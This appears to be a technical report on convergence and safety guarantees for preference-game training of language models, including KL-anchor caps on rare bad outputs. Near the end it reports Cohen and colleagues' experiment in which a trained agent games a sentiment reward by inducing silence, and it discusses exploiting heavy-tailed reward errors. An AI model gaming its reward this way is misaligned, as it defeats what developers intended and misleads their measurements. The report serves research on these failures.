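The condition on η comes from a delay, since each player responds to the opponent's current policy instead of the next one. An original derivation gives the same condition. Let d be the length of the current step and D the remaining distance to the equilibrium afterward. If each player could respond to the opponent's next policy, the game's contributions would cancel in the sum, because one player's gains are the other's losses. Responding to the old policy adds an error of at most ηL·d·D. The proximal penalty contributes a reduction of at least ½d², and the anchor penalty a reduction of at least ½ηβD². Together they cover the error for all d and D exactly when η ≤ β/L².

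### Nash-MD and its mixed opponent

Nash-MD uses the interpolated reference, m_t, both as the center of the KL penalty and as the opponent against which it scores new responses. Online mirror descent, the standard method for such games, also penalizes distance from m_t when applied to the anchored game, but it scores responses against π_t. This version of online mirror descent is magnetic mirror descent in another notation.

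With s = 1/(β+λ) as the step size, Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD satisfies

KL(π_β‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − sβ) KL(π_β‖π_t) + 2s².

Their proof combines two inequalities. The standard analysis of a mirror-descent step gives

KL(π_β‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π_β‖m_t) + s[ ½ − P(π_β ≻ m_t) ] + 2s².

The definition of the mixture gives

KL(π_β‖m_t) ≤ (1 − sβ) KL(π_β‖π_t) + sβ[ KL(π_β‖π_0) − KL(m_t‖π_0) ].

Substituting the second inequality into the first combines the two brackets into s[ ½ − P_β(π_β ≻ m_t) ], where P_β is the payoff of the anchored game. The equilibrium policy π_β has a payoff of at least ½ against any opponent in that game, so this term is never positive and can be dropped. The opponent must be m_t because mixing produces a KL term for m_t, which forms P_β only when combined with a payoff against the same policy.

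With a constant step size, the bound never falls below 2s/β. At that level, the shrinkage in one step exactly equals the added 2s². Munos and colleagues therefore let the steps shrink, with s_t = 2/(β(t+2)), and obtain

KL(π_β‖π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T+1)).

This is a slow guarantee. Bringing the divergence below 0.01 with β = 0.1 takes about 80,000 steps. The theorem on magnetic mirror descent, with L = ½, guarantees the same accuracy after about 160 steps from the anchor. (The starting divergence is at most 1/(2β), or 5 here, since otherwise a player could gain by switching from π_β to π_0.)

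Another original calculation shows that part of the constant-step residual is real. If training with a constant step converges, the mixture ends at the regularized equilibrium for a slightly larger anchor coefficient, β/(1 − sβ). The policy ends at the best anchored reply to that mixture, which is generally not π_β. The gap can still be much smaller than the bound. Take the circular preferences with anchor probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for y₁, y₂ and y₃, with β = 0.1 and s = 1. The regularized equilibrium is about 0.657, 0.335 and 0.0074, and Nash-MD ends at about 0.657, 0.337 and 0.0062. The divergence between them is about 0.0001, while the bound is 20.

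Sokota and colleagues' theorem on magnetic mirror descent shows that plain self-play, in which the opponent is the current policy, converges in its last iterate if updates are exact, β is positive and λ is large enough. Munos and colleagues do not expect this convergence. They also cite a proof for the same update in which the speed of convergence depends on the smallest nonzero probability in the reference policy, which is extremely small for a language model. Neither their own bound nor the magnetic mirror descent theorem contains this probability.

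### A loss for preference data

The updates so far require the win rate of every possible response. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, turn the update against the current policy into a loss that developers can minimize on sampled comparisons. The method, INPO for short, compares two responses y and y′ through the quantity

h(y, y′) = log( π(y)/π(y′) ) − β/(β+λ) · log( π_0(y)/π_0(y′) ) − λ/(β+λ) · log( π_t(y)/π_t(y′) ).

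h is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, measured against the interpolated reference. Taking the difference cancels the normalizing factor, a sum over all possible texts that is infeasible to compute. For the exact next policy, h equals the difference between the two responses' win rates against π_t, divided by β+λ.

Estimating those win rates accurately would take many comparisons per response. Zhang and colleagues instead draw both responses from π_t, ask a judge which one is better, and minimize the average of

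( h(winner, loser) − 1/(2(β+λ)) )².

This loss provably differs from the one with the true win rates only by a constant, so both have the same minimizer. The substitution works because both responses come from π_t, so each can serve as a random opponent for the other.

Their convergence theorem resembles the one for Nash-MD. With the same shrinking steps, the divergence satisfies

KL(π_β‖π_T) ≤ 32C² / (β²(T+1)), with C = max(Bβ, 1).

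B is an assumed bound on the absolute log-ratio of every response throughout training. The proof requires this bound because online mirror descent differentiates the anchor penalty at the current policy, which puts the log-ratio in the gradient. In Nash-MD, the anchor enters only through the mixture, and the gradient contains only win rates between 0 and 1.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, object that nobody has verified this assumption and that verifying it is not straightforward. But it always holds for exact updates that start at the anchor. Apart from a constant, each new log-ratio is a weighted average of the old one and P(y ≻ π_t)/β, which lies between 0 and 1/β, so B = 1/β is sufficient and C = 1. This argument is original to this report. The objection still applies to trained networks, which only approximate the minimizer at each iteration.

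The 1/T rate also understates how fast INPO can converge. INPO's exact update is the same as that of magnetic mirror descent, so with a constant λ of at least 1/(4β) it converges linearly, meaning that the divergence shrinks by a constant factor per step. Zhou and colleagues list online mirror descent as having a guarantee only for the average of its policies, but the theorem of Sokota and colleagues explains their remark that it kept pace with their own method at larger values of β.

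### Looking one step ahead

EGPO reduces the delay directly. It first takes an ordinary step against π_t to obtain a provisional policy, then returns to π_t and repeats the step with the provisional policy as the opponent. The anchor has the same weight in both steps.

For this method, Zhou and colleagues prove that

E[ KL(π_β‖π_T) ] ≤ (1 − sβ)^T · KL(π_β‖π_start) + 4σ² log(3N)/β, provided that s ≤ 1/(β + 2N + 1).

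Here N is the number of possible responses and σ measures the random error in the estimated win rates. The factor 1 − sβ is again λ/(β+λ). With exact win rates, the last term disappears and convergence is linear.

Looking ahead greatly speeds up convergence in the circular example. With β = 0.01 and s = 7, each full step near the equilibrium reduces the divergence by about 38%. A hundredfold reduction takes about 10 steps, compared with 430 for play against the current policy, although each step needs two rounds of scoring. The policy converges in about 16 steps even with β = 0, so the anchor is unnecessary for convergence in this example if the update accounts for the opponent's next move.

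The theorem does not cover steps this long. For three responses and β = 0.01, it requires s to be at most about 0.14. For a language model, N is the number of possible texts, so the largest allowed step is practically zero and the guaranteed rate is uninformative about real training.

Controlling the noise term also takes many comparisons. If a prompt has 1,000 possible responses and β = 0.1, guaranteeing a residual below 0.01 requires a σ of about 0.0056, which takes roughly 8,000 comparisons per response in every half-step. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the errors for different responses are independent. Still, theirs is the only one of these proofs for exact tabular policies (those with a separate parameter for every response) that covers noisy win rates.

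### Parameterized policies and the proximal point method

A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. The objective is then no longer concave in the parameters, and proofs that assume the probabilities can be adjusted directly no longer apply. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study this setting in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

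They begin with plain self-play, in which the policy takes gradient steps on the anchored game against its current self. In their sampled form, these steps are the same as those of Online IPO, an existing method for training on preferences. The proof relies on two constants. G limits how far the policy can move per unit of parameter change. The constant m comes from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which in this setting is

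‖gradient‖² + ε_PL ≥ 2m · exploitability.

The inequality rules out points where the gradient is zero but an opponent could still gain substantially. The allowance ε_PL reflects how well the network can represent the required policies.

With exact gradients, self-play then reduces the exploitability by a constant factor per step, down to a floor set by ε_PL, provided that

βm ≥ G².

This lower bound on the anchor coefficient β arises because exploitability compares the current policy with the best reply to it, and each update changes that best reply. Tiapkin and colleagues bound the resulting drift by a term proportional to G/√β, which can exceed the progress made by the gradient step when β is small. They leave open whether the lower bound is necessary or only a limitation of the proof. Sokota and colleagues need no minimum β, because with unrestricted distributions a smaller step can always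 compensate for a weaker anchor.

To remove the lower bound, Tiapkin and colleagues add the proximal point method as an outer loop. The anchored game stays the same throughout. In outer round k, both players also pay λ times their KL divergence from the previous outer policy π_k, and the next outer policy π_{k+1} is the equilibrium of this more strongly penalized game. In the common formula, the opponent o_t is therefore π_{t+1} itself, so there is no delay at all. Near the equilibrium of the circular example, one exact outer step multiplies the divergence by

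λ² / ( (β+λ)² + 1/108 ),

which is below 1 for every λ, even when β = 0.

The next policy appears on both sides of its own equation, so each round needs an inner loop of self-play. The inner game is an anchored game with coefficient β+λ, centered on the interpolated reference. A sufficiently large λ therefore satisfies the stability condition however small β is. For the outer loop, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that

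KL(π_β‖π_k) ≤ (1 + β/(2λ))^{−k} · KL(π_β‖π_0) + 2ε/β²,

where ε measures the error in the inner solutions. The target is still the regularized equilibrium for the original β. If λ is ten times β, a hundredfold reduction takes about 94 outer rounds.

A weak anchor is thus permissible, but the number of outer rounds grows with λ/β, and the same inner error does more harm when β is small. The combined method, PP-SPG, needs the same order of computation as self-play does when it is stable. For a single prompt, reaching exploitability ε takes on the order of 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. With many prompts, the general bounds rise to 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons. These orders omit constants that depend on β and the reference policy, and the proofs require batches that grow during training.

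Nash Prox, the practical version, keeps the proximal center as a slowly updated moving average of the model's parameters instead of replacing it after each inner loop. The convergence theorem covers only the version that replaces the center.

The loss of Nash Prox is nearly identical to INPO's. Both compare the trained policy with the interpolated reference and set the same target for the difference between winner and loser. But INPO draws responses from the frozen policy π_t, which makes π_t the opponent, while Nash Prox draws them from the policy in training, so the opponent changes as that policy is updated. Sampling from the policy in training turns a step against the current policy into an approximation of the proximal point step.

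### The case for the unregularized equilibrium

All of these proofs have π_β as their target. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that the target should instead be the Nash equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty, because the preference model describes what people want. That policy wins at least half the time against every alternative. An anchor pulls training toward a different policy, which may fail to reflect people's true preferences. Strengthening the anchor speeds up convergence but increases this distortion.

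For the circular preferences with anchor probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a smaller β moves the regularized equilibrium closer to the unregularized one, which is uniform, but increases the guaranteed number of steps. With β = 0.1, the regularized equilibrium gives y₁ a probability of about 0.66, and an opponent that always answers y₂ beats it 61% of the time. With β = 0.01, the probabilities are about 0.30, 0.42 and 0.28, and the best opponent wins only 52% of the time, but the guaranteed number of steps for a hundredfold reduction is about a hundred times larger.

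Magnetic preference optimization (MPO) avoids this trade-off by moving the anchor. It solves a regularized game, makes the solution the new anchor, and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that each new solution is strictly closer in KL divergence to the set of unregularized equilibria, unless it is already in that set. They also prove that the sequence of solutions converges to one of these equilibria. Within each round, they use the linear convergence rate of magnetic mirror descent. They extend the argument to approximate solutions but give no convergence rate across rounds.

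The outer loop is the proximal point method with no fixed anchor. In the circular example, with a penalty weight of 0.1, each exact round roughly halves the divergence from the uniform policy. Wang and colleagues also prove a linear bound for a fixed number of steps per round, but it applies to the distance to the current round's equilibrium, which changes at the next reset. That bound alone doesn't show how fast the policy approaches the final target.

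The practical algorithm departs from this theory in an important way. To save memory, Wang and colleagues keep the opponent fixed during each round and replace it together with the anchor at the end. Each round then solves a problem with a fixed reward, and its exact solution is

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) exp( P(y ≻ π_old)/β ).

This is ordinary mirror descent without an anchor. In the circular example with β = 0.1, each completed round nearly doubles the divergence from equilibrium instead of halving it. Both figures are original calculations for policies close to uniform. This growth may not matter over the three or four rounds in the experiments, but the convergence theorem does not cover the algorithm tested.

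COMAL, another method with a moving anchor, also aims at the unregularized equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues describe it as repeatedly solving a game with a KL penalty toward a reference, then replacing the reference with the solution. They classify its guarantee as asymptotic, meaning convergence without a stated rate. Their own method has a similar outer loop but retains a separate penalty toward the original model, which keeps the target at π_β.

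Optimistic multiplicative weights dispenses with the anchor altogether. It predicts the opponent's next move by extrapolating from the last two:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( [ 2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1}) ]/λ ).

Munos and colleagues cite a proof that the method's last iterate converges to the Nash equilibrium. In the circular example with short steps, each step shrinks the divergence by a fraction of about 1/(108λ²), while self-play without an anchor increases it by the same fraction.

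In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) draw the same distinction between fixed and moving references for other games, in which the players have private information. They write that magnetic mirror descent has guarantees only for a quantal response equilibrium, a general name for equilibria of this regularized kind, so its exploitability stays above zero in the limit. They contrast it with Regularized Nash Dynamics, which periodically resets its reference policy and converges to a Nash equilibrium. This does not conflict with the MPO theorem, because they describe magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet, whereas MPO resets the magnet after each round.

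A fixed anchor can also give a good approximation to the unregularized game. Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO with a uniform anchor and β = ε/(4 log N) brings the unregularized duality gap (the sum of the gains available against both players) below ε in on the order of 1/(sε) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, this is a result about solving games rather than training language models, because no developer would want to keep a language model close to a uniform distribution over all texts.

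The choice of target depends mainly on how far the preference model can be trusted. If it is accurate for every possible response, and the original model has no other property worth preserving, Wang and colleagues are right that the anchor only introduces a bias. But Munos and colleagues note that a preference model, like a reward model, may be less accurate far from the reference policy. The unregularized equilibrium also reflects the model's mistakes there.

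Small errors in the preference model can greatly change the unregularized equilibrium. Suppose people are indifferent among all responses to a prompt, but the model gives one of them a 51% chance of beating each of the others. The unregularized equilibrium puts all its probability on that response. With β = 0.1, the regularized equilibrium makes its odds relative to the others only about 11% higher than under the anchor. Even if the 51% reflected a real preference, the unregularized equilibrium would give everyone the same response when only a slim majority preferred it.

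The regularized equilibrium also has a guarantee of its own in the unregularized game. Because π_β is the best anchored reply to itself, every other policy π′ satisfies

P(π′ ≻ π_β) − ½ ≤ β[ KL(π′‖π_0) − KL(π_β‖π_0) ].

A policy can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time only if it is further from the anchor. With β = 0.1, an opponent that wins 60% of the time must be at least 1 unit of KL further away. This bound is also original to this report, though it follows in one line from the definition of equilibrium. Someone who distrusts the preference model far from the anchor has little reason to care about such an opponent, but someone who trusts it everywhere will see the 60% win rate as a failure to satisfy people's preferences.

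In the table below, N is the number of possible responses, T is the number of steps, and ε is the required accuracy. "Linear" means the divergence shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

| Method | Target | Guaranteed rate | Main conditions | Does the anchor stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | π_β | Linear, factor λ/(β+λ) | Exact win rates; λ ≥ L²/β | Yes |
| Nash-MD | π_β | 8/(β²(T+1)) | Exact win rates; shrinking steps | Yes |
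| INPO | π_β | 32C²/(β²(T+1)) | Exact minimization; bounded log-ratios; shrinking steps | Yes |
| EGPO | π_β | Linear, factor λ/(β+λ), down to a noise floor | Step size at most 1/(β+2N+1) | Yes |
| Self-play policy gradient | π_β | About 1/ε updates for one prompt | Well-behaved parameterization; βm ≥ G²; growing batches | Yes |
| PP-SPG | π_β | Same order as self-play policy gradient | Well-behaved parameterization; accurate inner solutions; no minimum β | Yes |
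| MPO, theoretical version | Unregularized equilibrium | Linear within a round; no rate across rounds | Accurate solution of each round's game | No, it resets after each round |
| COMAL | Unregularized equilibrium | Convergence without a stated rate | Repeated solution of regularized games | No, it resets after each round |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Unregularized equilibrium | Last-iterate convergence | Exact win rates | No anchor |

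## Whether the limit on rare bad outputs survives

The safety argument for an anchor requires that a behavior the original model almost never shows stay rare, even if the reward wrongly favors it. The convergence proofs address a different question, which is where training ends. With a fixed anchor and a bounded reward, any behavior can become more common only up to a definite limit. Exact two-penalty updates stay within the same limit at every step. Approximate updates can exceed it, and by more when the proximal coefficient λ is large.

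### The cap under a fixed anchor

Let R be the range of the reward for a prompt, the highest value minus the lowest. Under the fixed-anchor optimum, the probability of a response relative to the anchor is exp( r(y)/β )/Z. Since Z is the anchor's average of exp( r/β ), it cannot be smaller than the lowest value of exp( r/β ). Therefore

π*(y) / π_0(y) ≤ e^{R/β}.

This density-ratio bound holds for every response, so it also holds for the total probability of any set of responses, such as all answers that insult the user. Similarly, if c(y) ≥ 0 measures how bad response y is, its expected value under π* is at most e^{R/β} times its expected value under π_0. This is true even if developers don't know c or can't measure it, and even if the reward is wrong, as long as its values stay within the range.

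The cap's protection depends on R/β. For R = 1, the table shows the highest probability a type of bad output can reach if the anchor produces it once in a million responses. The last column uses a slightly sharper bound, in which e^{R/β} multiplies the odds instead of the probability.

| Anchor coefficient β | Cap e^{R/β} | Highest probability of the bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million |
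| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 0.2 | 148 | 148 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

For a one-in-a-million output, the cap stops being useful once β falls below about 0.07, because the odds can then reach one to one. Many training runs use smaller values. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried coefficients from 0.0025 to 0.1 with preferences between 0 and 1. Only the largest of these would keep such an output from becoming common in the worst case.

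The worst case requires the bad output to get the highest reward and nearly everything else the lowest. In the three-response example with β = 0.2, the best response becomes 43 times as likely as under the anchor, although the cap is 148. The increase is smaller than the cap because the second response also scores fairly well and takes some of the probability.

The cap also applies to one response at a time. Suppose some harm requires two bad responses to separate prompts, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the anchor. With β = 0.5, each can become 7.4 times as likely, so the combination can become 55 times as likely. The cap therefore protects less well against harms that build up over many responses.

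### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, an older proposal, imposes the cap directly. It ranks the responses of a trusted base policy by reward and samples from the top fraction q of that policy's probability. No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, so expected harm, however it is measured, can rise by at most that factor. With q = 0.1, the limit is tenfold. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's quantilizer as an error-tolerant alternative to maximizing expected utility.

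A commenter in the online discussion *explained simply quantilizers* argues that the important part of Taylor's work was an optimality theorem, since RLHF already has a term that keeps the policy near a base policy. According to the theorem, no method does better than quantilizing when we know only that the true cost has a bounded expected value under the base policy.

Because the cost might fall entirely on any single response, a policy can keep every possible cost within K times its original value only by keeping every response within K times its original probability. Under this condition, a policy maximizes expected reward by raising the best responses to the limit until no probability is left to assign, as a quantilizer with q = 1/K does.

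A quantilizer is the efficient choice for limiting the largest probability ratio to the anchor, so it earns more reward than a KL-penalized policy with the same largest ratio. The KL penalty is instead efficient for limiting the average log-ratio. In the three-response example, the KL-penalized policy has an expected reward of 0.584 and makes no response more than 43 times as likely as the anchor does. A quantilizer with the same largest ratio gives the third response 43% of the time and the second 57%, for an expected reward of 0.713. But it never gives the first response, which the anchor gave 90% of the time, and its KL divergence from the anchor is 2.66 instead of 1.67. (These figures are original calculations.)

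Another difference is that a quantilizer uses only the ranking of responses, so multiplying all rewards by ten leaves its cap unchanged. The same scaling raises the cap for a KL penalty from e^{R/β} to e^{10R/β}.

### Every exact step obeys the same cap

Suppose the reward r_t can change at every step, as it does when it is the win rate against a changing opponent. The two-penalty update then gives

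ℓ_{t+1}(y) = ( λ ℓ_t(y) + r_t(y) ) / (β+λ) + constant,

where ℓ_t(y) is the log-ratio as before. Let s_t be the spread of the log-ratios, the largest minus the smallest. The constant cancels, and the spread of a sum is at most the sum of the spreads, so

s_{t+1} ≤ ( λ s_t + R ) / (β+λ).

Training starts at the anchor, where the spread is zero. Whenever s_t is at most R/β, the right-hand side is at most ( λR/β + R )/(β+λ), which equals R/β. The spread therefore never exceeds R/β. Both policies' probabilities sum to one, so at least one response has a log-ratio of zero or less, and the largest log-ratio cannot exceed the spread. It follows that

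π_t(y) ≤ e^{R/β} π_0(y) for every response y and every step t.

This proof is original. It makes no assumption about the opponent, so it covers the exact updates of magnetic mirror descent, Nash-MD, INPO, EGPO and the proximal point method. The reward is a win rate in all of them, and R is at most 1. The bounded log-ratio that Zhang and colleagues assume for INPO is a special case.

The proof also does not require convergence. If λ is too small for self-play to settle, the policy may keep cycling, but no response ever exceeds the cap. The cap still holds if λ changes from step to step. If training starts from a checkpoint away from the anchor, the initial spread adds a term that shrinks by the factor ρ = λ/(β+λ) at each step.

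The cap has to be calculated with the anchor coefficient, not the total KL weight. A dual-KL objective with a total weight of 0.5 and an anchor share of 0.2 has an anchor coefficient of 0.1. If the anchor produces a bad output once in a million responses, the limit is therefore 2.2%, whereas using the total weight would give 7.4 in a million. The policy satisfies that lower limit after one step, but the limit rises to about 830 in a million after five steps and about 0.75% after ten. A short test run could thus make the objective look safer than it would be over a long run.

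The moving center has an advantage when a reward is wrong only for a while. Suppose β = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, and in one round a faulty judge gives a bad response the highest score and every other response the lowest. That round adds R/(β+λ) = 1 to the bad response's log-ratio relative to the others, making it about 2.7 times likelier relative to them. Fully solving the fixed-anchor problem in that round would add 10, a factor of about 22,026. The moving center's smaller error takes longer to disappear, because each later step removes only a tenth of what remains. If the judge stays faulty, both methods end with the same cap.

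Shani and colleagues prove a related but weaker result. Their mirror-descent algorithm for conversations starts at the anchor and takes the same kind of two-penalty step, and its reward can differ in every round. For conversations of H turns, they show that every log-ratio stays between H log μ_min − 1/β and log(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the smallest positive probability the anchor gives any response. They get the lower limit by following a similar recursion back to the start. The upper limit follows only from the fact that no probability can exceed one, so it would allow even the rarest response to become certain.

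For single-turn training with preferences between 0 and 1, the spread argument replaces these limits with −1/β and 1/β. This removes μ_min from the convergence bound that Munos and colleagues judge to be worse than their own.

### Errors that favor the same response

Real updates miss their targets. If each step can distort the log-ratio of one response relative to another by up to ε, the accumulated error has the same limit as with a fixed reward, and the bound becomes

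s_t ≤ R/β + ε(β+λ)/β.

Tiapkin and colleagues set λ to ten times β in their synthetic games, which makes the multiplier (β+λ)/β equal to 11. The next table applies this multiplier to the one-in-a-million output with R = 1 and β = 0.5, where the exact cap is 7.4 in a million.

| λ/β | Error multiplier | Limit with ε = 0.01 | Limit with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.5 in a million | 8.2 in a million |
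| 1 | 2 | 7.5 in a million | 9.0 in a million |
| 10 | 11 | 8.2 in a million | 22 in a million |
| 100 | 101 | 20 in a million | 15% |

An error of 0.1 changes a response's relative probability by only about 10% in one step, which would be hard to notice. But when the steps are short, the policy takes many of them before the anchor corrects the accumulated error.

These figures assume that the error favors the same response at every step. If the errors were independent from step to step with a standard deviation of ε, their accumulated effect would have a standard deviation of only 2.4ε at λ = 10β. But some errors in a neural network may well be systematic. For example, training on ordinary requests might make the model more willing to comply in general, and each step would then make harmful compliance more likely.

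Tiapkin and colleagues prove a bound for approximate proximal steps that also allows for errors, but it limits the average distance over prompts, so the distance could be much larger on a few rare ones. They note that they cannot control the sequence of reference policies uniformly over all prompts, which a cap for every prompt would require.

### Responses that never appear in a batch

The assumption that every log-ratio has a small error is optimistic for rare responses. INPO's full loss averages over all pairs of responses that the current policy could produce, but the algorithm minimizes it on a finite sample. If a bad output has a probability of one in a million, 20,000 pairs have a 4% chance of containing it. If the sample doesn't contain it, the loss doesn't directly constrain its log-ratio, and its new probability depends on how the network generalizes from other responses.

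Even the full loss gives little weight to such an output. Suppose its log-ratio is too high by 5, enough to make it 148 times likelier than it should be. About two pairs in a million contain it, so the error adds roughly 0.00005 to the loss. For evenly matched responses with β = 0.1 and λ = 1, randomness in the judge's choices alone leaves a loss of about 0.2. A training curve would not reveal the problem. (These are original estimates.)

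Sampling eventually corrects large increases. If the output's probability reached one in a thousand, the same 20,000 pairs would contain it about 40 times, and the loss would start pulling its log-ratio back toward the right value. But at one in ten thousand, already a hundred times its probability under the anchor, it would appear only about four times.

Training with a single penalty can also miss an increase in the probability of rare bad outputs, because PPO subtracts the anchor's log-ratio only for the text it samples. With a moving center, the missed increase becomes part of the next center, and a large λ then preserves most of it.

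Whether the cap survives can also depend on how a method updates its center. A center that averages the log-probabilities of past policies preserves the cap, because the average's spread cannot exceed the largest individual spread. Nash Prox instead averages the network's parameters. The two averages may nearly agree when the changes are small, but the proof does not apply exactly to parameter averaging.

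### Lowering β or moving the anchor

Some training schedules gradually lower (anneal) β. The spread argument then gives a cap of e^{R/β_min}, where β_min is the lowest value so far. If β goes to zero, the cap disappears. Schedules that adjust β to keep the measured KL from the anchor near a target can also remove the cap, because they lower β whenever the KL is below the target. If β later rises, the excess spread shrinks by the factor ρ at each step.

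Moving the anchor loosens the cap by the same factor each round. In methods such as MPO and COMAL, each round has a cap of e^{R/β} relative to the anchor at the start of that round, so the cap relative to the original model is e^{mR/β} after m rounds. With R = 1 and β = 0.5, this cap is a factor of 7.4 after one round, 55 after two, 403 after three and 22,026 after five. The five-round cap is the same as for a fixed anchor with β = 0.1.

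A few resets therefore still leave a calculable limit if the developer sets the number of rounds in advance, but no single limit holds for every number of rounds. The same is true of an update whose only penalty is toward the recent policy, for which the bound after t steps is e^{tR/λ}.

### Rewards with extreme values

The two-penalty update also inherits the weaknesses of the fixed-anchor objective, including its need for a bounded reward. A reward model may occasionally give a bizarre text an enormous score. If R is 10 instead of 1, the cap at β = 0.5 rises from 7.4 to 485 million.

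Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the extreme case in which the measured reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of high values falls more slowly than any exponential. They treat this reward as true utility plus an error, and prove that some policies have both an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the anchor. If the heavy tail comes from the error, such a policy can be no more useful than the original model.

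The construction moves a small amount of probability to extremely high rewards. For example, suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x², so a reward above one million has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 makes these responses ten million times more likely and adds at least 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. No positive β solves the problem, because Z, the anchor's average of exp(r/β), is infinite for any heavy-tailed reward. The formula for π* and the cap are therefore undefined.

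Even without heavy tails, a small KL divergence is therefore no substitute for a cap on individual responses. In the worst case, a policy at a KL divergence of 0.1 from the anchor could raise an output's probability from one in a million to about 1.2%, and a policy at a divergence of 1.67 could raise it to 15% (original calculations). The cap follows from the penalty's exact solution and a bounded reward, and a developer cannot infer it from the average log-ratio measured after training.

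Kwa and colleagues prove a more favorable result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true utility. If the true utility has no upper bound, it grows without limit as β goes to zero. However, they doubt that errors are independent in practice.

They also tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that a policy could exploit while keeping KL low. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would require 13.35 units of KL and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but they are little evidence about the far tail of other models' scores.

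Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this failure. Preference games already have one, because a win rate lies between 0 and 1. With an ordinary reward model, developers can limit the score of each response. Limiting only the policy's average score is not enough, because a few extreme responses could still produce a high average while the rest of the policy's behavior barely changes.

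Quantilizers keep their limit on rare bad outputs even with heavy-tailed rewards, because they use only the ranking of responses by reward. They can still become useless. Kwa and colleagues analyze sampling from the base policy conditional on the reward exceeding a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. If the error in the reward is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected utility back to that of the base policy, because the highest-ranked responses are those with the largest errors.

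### Anchors that are not safe themselves

The cap limits how much training can multiply the anchor's rate of bad behavior, so the highest rate it allows depends on the anchor. If the original model already gives harmful answers 1% of the time, a factor of 7.4 allows about 7%.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an anchor that imitates people does not guarantee staying close to the people themselves. An imitator trained on finite data cannot rule out every action missing from the data. In their example, a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator takes it with a small probability. A policy identical to the imitator then has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

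Their main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favors those with short programs. One possible explanation is that the person being imitated will behave as usual until some unprecedented event and then pursue the reward by any means. Past data doesn't contradict this, and the extra program describing the event and the new behavior may be short, so the imitator has to give the explanation some weight. An optimizer can wait for the event and then switch to that behavior, with a total KL divergence roughly proportional to the length of the extra program.

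More data helps very little. It makes unprecedented events more complicated to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An extra 20 bits of program length correspond to a probability of about one in a million. Under the cap, an optimizer with R = 1 and β = 0.1 could raise that probability to about 2%, and with β = 0.05 it could make the behavior almost certain.

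Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, as the anchor. An agent played a teacher talking to a simulated student, and its reward depended on how positive a sentiment classifier rated each student reply. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 units for each conversation of up to 256 tokens. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, because once both sides had gone silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence, and continuing added little.

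Another language model rated the original Mixtral's transcripts better than those of agents with a total KL budget of 10 units 85% of the time, and 89% of the time when the budget was 20 units. Lengthening the conversations without changing the total budget did not weaken the effect. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with the 10-unit budget and became more frequent with the 20-unit budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the KL divergence of a whole conversation instead of the average per token.

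The experiment used a hard KL budget instead of a penalty, so it does not test the cap. A budget of 10 units would let a one-in-a-million behavior reach a probability of about 76%. The rewards also added up over the conversation, so R was larger than 1, and the agents with a 20-unit budget changed their line spacing to fit in more replies. Cohen and colleagues had first tried a constant penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. We would expect this trade-off when R/β is large.

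They do not recommend replacing KL with another distance. Total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves from some actions to others, would be worse. If it is the only constraint, an optimizer moves probability solely to the actions with the highest reward, even if a perfectly trustworthy anchor would never take them. A finite KL divergence from the anchor at least rules out actions to which the anchor assigns zero probability.

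Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the anchor. It considers all sufficiently plausible explanations of the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Where the explanations disagree, these probabilities sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among those it considers, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted person would. A cap relative to this anchor is then also a cap relative to the person, provided that asking for help counts as another response with a reward in the same range. The idealized version cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it with a real language model.

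## Experiments in small games

The convergence theorems mostly assume exact updates, but neural networks don't make exact updates. Researchers can test inexact updates in a small game because they can compute the regularized equilibrium, or at least the best reply to any policy, and measure how far training ends from its target. Such experiments can show where a method ends up, how fast it gets there and whether it cycles, but they are a poor guide to training with a very large number of possible responses or an inaccurate reward model. The largest preference game discussed here has 100 responses, and nearly all the experiments use the true payoffs.

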